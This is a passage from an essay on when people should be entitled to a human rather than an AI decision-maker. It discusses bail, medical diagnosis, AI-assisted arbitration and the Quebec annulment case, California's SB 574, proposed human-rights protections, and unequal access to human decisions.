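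Bail is different because a defendant whom a judge wrongly releases may harm someone else, while wrongful jailing harms the defendant himself. If 200 of the 300 extra errors were wrongful releases, most of the harm would fall on people who had no say in the choice. Defendants who expected the machine to rate them as dangerous would also have the most reason to ask for a judge, so offering the choice could do more harm than the example suggests.

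Benefits and credit decisions fall between these cases. A wrongful refusal hurts the applicant, while a wrongful grant costs taxpayers or the bank, which may charge other borrowers more. Letting individuals choose works best where they bear most of the risk themselves.

### Refusing an AI diagnosis

The bioethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm have argued that patients should be able to refuse AI in diagnosis and treatment planning. Their reasons include that doctors have a role in helping patients form preferences and act on them, that AI systems can be biased and hard to understand, and that patients may reasonably worry about what medical AI will do to society.

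More accurate AI would weaken the worry about bias but leave most of the other worries in place. *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020) accepts their conclusion but objects to basing the right on patients' rational interests, because someone would then have to judge each patient's ideology or religion. This is a good objection, since hospitals do not judge the religious beliefs of patients who refuse blood transfusions.

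Ploug and Holm (2022) later defended a further right in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, and added that the second opinion need not come from a physician. If it can come from another AI system, a patient could check a diagnosis without giving up accuracy. But a second AI opinion would not help a patient who wants a human involved, so it cannot replace the right to refuse.

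*Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* holds that a patient's right to refuse AI is meaningful only if there is a clinically reasonable alternative. In a pilot survey on ethical guidance, *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, one respondent asked what would happen if AI routinely read scans and humans lost the skill. In the example, if lack of practice raised the doctors' error rate from 12 to 20 percent, the 3,000 patients who chose them would receive 540 more wrong diagnoses than they would from the AI, instead of 300 more.

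Hospitals would also have to pay for the doctors' practice. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* concludes that patients have a real but limited say over the use of AI, and that demands for parallel staff are among their weaker claims. That seems right for reading scans. But a patient who wants a doctor to explain the result and discuss treatment is asking for much less than a second radiology department, so a hospital has less excuse to refuse. The law leaves much of this open for now. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* finds that neither the EU nor the Council of Europe explicitly recognizes a patient's right against automated medical decisions.

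### Arbitration by consent

In arbitration, the two sides of a dispute agree to let a private decision-maker settle it instead of a court. Arbitration seems a natural place to let people choose a machine to decide, because an error usually harms one of the two sides, and both have agreed to the process.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has gone some way toward offering this. In November 2025 it launched an "AI Arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The system summarizes each side's claims, and the parties correct the summaries. The system then analyzes the main issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises and issues. The AAA reports on its *AI Arbitrator* page that cases finish 20 to 25 percent faster and cost at least 35 percent less. The parties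 never see the draft award, so they cannot tell how much the human changed.

Both sides must opt in to the system. The law firm Quinn Emanuel (2026) reported that, partly for this reason, it had not issued an award by March 2026. A company that benefits from delay, for example because it owes the other side money, has little reason to agree to a faster process.

It is unclear whether parties could go further and do without the human. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the law professor Amy Schmitz notes that under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, courts must enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms. That favors enforcing an agreement to let a machine decide, but she doubts a court would enforce an award that no human had approved.

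In *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, a dispute over payments to a care provider, the parties chose a human arbitrator but arguably got a decision made by AI. The Quebec Superior Court annulled the award on April 22, 2026. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports that an AI tool had invented every legal citation in the award. The court held that parties who select an arbitrator are entitled to have that person decide, according to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*. The arbitrator had relied on the invented sources without checking them, and so had effectively delegated his authority.

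The right to a human decision that the ruling protects comes from the parties' agreement, so an arbitrator who secretly delegated a case to an AI would break that agreement even if the AI were more accurate. The court also worried that AI might be unable to exercise discretion, but it did not have to decide what happens when both parties knowingly choose a machine.

California has limited the choice with a law, enacted on September 30, 2026, that bars arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI (CalMatters, *SB 574*, 2026). The AAA opposed the bill (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 574*, 2026). Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* predicted that an earlier draft would make the AI Arbitrator "virtually unusable" in the state. The law's effect may depend largely on whether drafting an award counts as part of deciding the case.

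The ban is easier to justify for workers than for construction companies, since two companies with lawyers can protect their own interests. The AAA expects to extend its tool to consumer and employment disputes. If Marta, the warehouse worker dismissed by software, had been required to accept AI arbitration to get the job, her signature would be little evidence that she wanted it. A narrower law could have let parties choose a machine after a dispute had arisen, when they know what is at stake and getting work doesn't depend on agreeing.

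### Tests for reserving decisions to humans

A legislature has to decide for everyone when individual choice would put other people at risk. The arguments for a human decider suggest four tests. A decision might need a human if it puts life or liberty at stake, if the state imposes it by force, if it belongs to an existing relationship of care, or if it depends more on values than on facts.

| Decision | Life or liberty at stake | State coercion | Relationship of care | Value judgment |
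|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Bail | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Benefits | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Credit | No | No | No | Rarely |
| Diagnosis | Often | No | Yes | Rarely |

Elena's loan fails every test, even though Article 22 covers it.

Benefits decisions need to be divided more finely. Whether a family's income is below a limit is a question of fact. Accusing someone of fraud and seizing their money is coercive and involves judging whether they meant to deceive. An agency could therefore let a machine grant claims but require an official to decide on penalties. Refusals are harder to classify, because they don't involve force but can still lead to a family losing its home.

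The tests conflict most sharply over diagnosis. The relationship between doctor and patient is a reason to leave it to a human, but whether a lump is cancerous is a matter of fact, and a more accurate diagnosis may save the patient's life. A doctor could rely on a machine to identify the cancer, then decide with the patient whether another six months of life are worth the side effects of chemotherapy.

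Bail decisions involve a similar division. Estimating the chance that a defendant will commit a violent crime is a matter of prediction, while deciding what level of risk justifies jailing someone is a moral and political question. A legislature could answer the second question in advance by setting a risk threshold, which a machine would then apply. Huq could accept this arrangement, but Tasioulas would object that nobody is then accountable for jailing a particular defendant.

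Sentencing meets three of the four tests. The objection from accuracy is also weakest there, because nobody can check most sentences against a correct answer. A government that keeps human judges for sentencing may get many more errors than it would with AI, or no more at all.

High stakes alone are therefore a poor reason to exclude machines, because higher stakes also make avoidable errors more harmful. The argument for a human is stronger when the decision is both coercive and a matter of values. Sentencing and part of the bail decision meet both conditions, and removing children from their parents probably does too.

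### Whether human rights law needs a new right

Sir Geoffrey Vos, who heads the civil courts of England and Wales, uses a different test in *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?* (2024). He places decisions on a spectrum. Calculations of pensions, benefits and injury damages are at one end, and people may be content to leave these to machines. Decisions that he thinks depend on human empathy are at the other end: whether to take a child from its parents, whether to turn off life support, and how far emotional mitigation should reduce a sentence.

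Vos doubts that existing human rights law protects people's interest in having humans make such decisions. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees an independent and impartial tribunal, but an AI might one day prove fair and impartial. He is also unsure that Article 8, on private and family life, covers the problem. So he suggests, as a starting point for debate, a right to "material human consideration" of decisions that require empathy or emotional intelligence.

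This right would not depend on humans being more accurate than AI, which Vos expects to become at least as reliable as people even at tasks that involve some empathy. He wants a new right partly because he thinks economic pressure will otherwise leave existing laws with little practical effect. An AI may take minutes to write a judgment that a judge would need weeks to check. A French judge warned him that an official can comply with the law by signing a long list of decisions that a machine has prepared.

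Vos admits that the line is hard to draw. He points out that even a mechanical decision can cause strong feelings, as when an injured pedestrian receives less money than expected. But making a decision that upsets someone does not necessarily require empathy. An exam result can ruin a student's summer, but the marker should still ignore that. The harder cases are those where people disagree about whether empathy should affect the result, such as a sympathetic defendant's appeal.

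His proposals have since become more specific. In *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Vos (2025) said that lawyers should consider whether and how to amend the Convention. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026) predicts that machines will decide many routine cases, at first only when the parties agree. He wants legislation and fully informed consent before anyone gives up a human judge, and he wants humans to make the final appellate decisions about people's basic rights. He reasons that a government may use AI to set someone's pension, but a court is that person's last chance to challenge the decision.

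Having humans decide only final appeals would add far fewer errors than having them decide every case. If 500 of the 10,000 people in the example reached a human judge, and the human error rate was still ten percentage points higher than the AI's in those cases, there would be 50 extra errors instead of 1,000. The real gap could be larger or smaller, since appeals may be harder than average for both humans and AI.

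Consent is the weak part of his plan. In 2024 he dismissed a consent requirement as useless, because organizations would collect consent as routinely as websites do for cookies. His 2026 plan adds legislation and public debate, but he also predicts that acceptance will "rapidly become automatic" once parties see how much faster and cheaper the machine is. Someone who cannot wait for a human hearing has little real choice, even if the court informs her well.

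Yuval Shany, who has argued for a new international right to a human decision, offers another reason for one in *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*. He suggests that deciding someone's fate implies a higher rank, so letting machines decide may imply that they rank above people. This may explain why some people feel demeaned when a machine decides, but control does not always imply rank. A minister has to stop at a red light, and nobody thinks the light outranks her. Shany accepts that many people may prefer an AI, and he considers it a central question for any such right how much choice individuals should have.

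### Who gets a human

Letting people choose between a human and an AI has a further problem if the human option costs money. In *Analog Privilege*, Maroussia Lévesque, a doctoral candidate at Harvard Law School, uses the title phrase for the unearned ability to avoid AI and be treated personally by humans. One of her examples comes from a parent involved with American child welfare services. Prediction systems flag poor families who seek publicly funded mental health care as possible cases of child mistreatment, while families who pay a private therapist for the same condition remain invisible to the system. She also contrasts wealthy litigants who have human lawyers with people who rely on cheap legal software, and ordinary social media users with prominent ones whose posts get human review.

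The cost example complicates this. Suppose the agency charges for a human decision, and the 30 percent who choose one are those who can afford it. If the official errs in 12 percent of cases and the machine in 2 percent, they have paid for a less accurate decision. They gain only if they get something else for their money. They might get someone better than the average official, such as a private doctor who spends an hour on each patient and also uses the AI. They might hope for a lenient official whose mistakes tend to favor them. Or, like the families with private therapists, they might avoid the system altogether, so that nobody judges them.

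Letting only people with money speak to a human could do harm even if it brought them no better results. It would mark everyone sent to the machine as less important, so Susienka's concern about what a decision expresses would apply more strongly than if everyone went before the machine.

The reverse danger is that poor people get human decisions while richer people get more accurate ones from AI. Lévesque accepts that some AI could reduce inequality, and she counts being shut out of a beneficial system as a form of vulnerability, just like being locked into a harmful one. If the law required officials to decide every benefits claim while private clinics and insurers used the best AI, the 1,000 extra errors would fall largely on people who depend on the state.

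Vos says that the English justice system of 1873 served only the wealthy, and he estimates that 15 million people in England and Wales now have a civil dispute every year. Many of them could never afford a lawyer and a full hearing, so if a machine doesn't decide their case, they may realistically get no decision at all. But Vos also warns that large caseloads create pressure to use machines for cases they are unsuited to decide, and poor people are likely to have the least power to object.

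A government can reduce both dangers by not charging for access to either human or AI decision-makers. In cases that can lead to prison, rich and poor defendants should go before the same kind of judge. Where people are offered a choice, as they might be in a public hospital, the human option should be free and take no longer than the AI one. That costs money, but a benefits agency that automated routine grants could move its officials to fraud penalties and appeals, where they would have more time for each case. The plan would fail if the government used automation to justify dismissing those officials.
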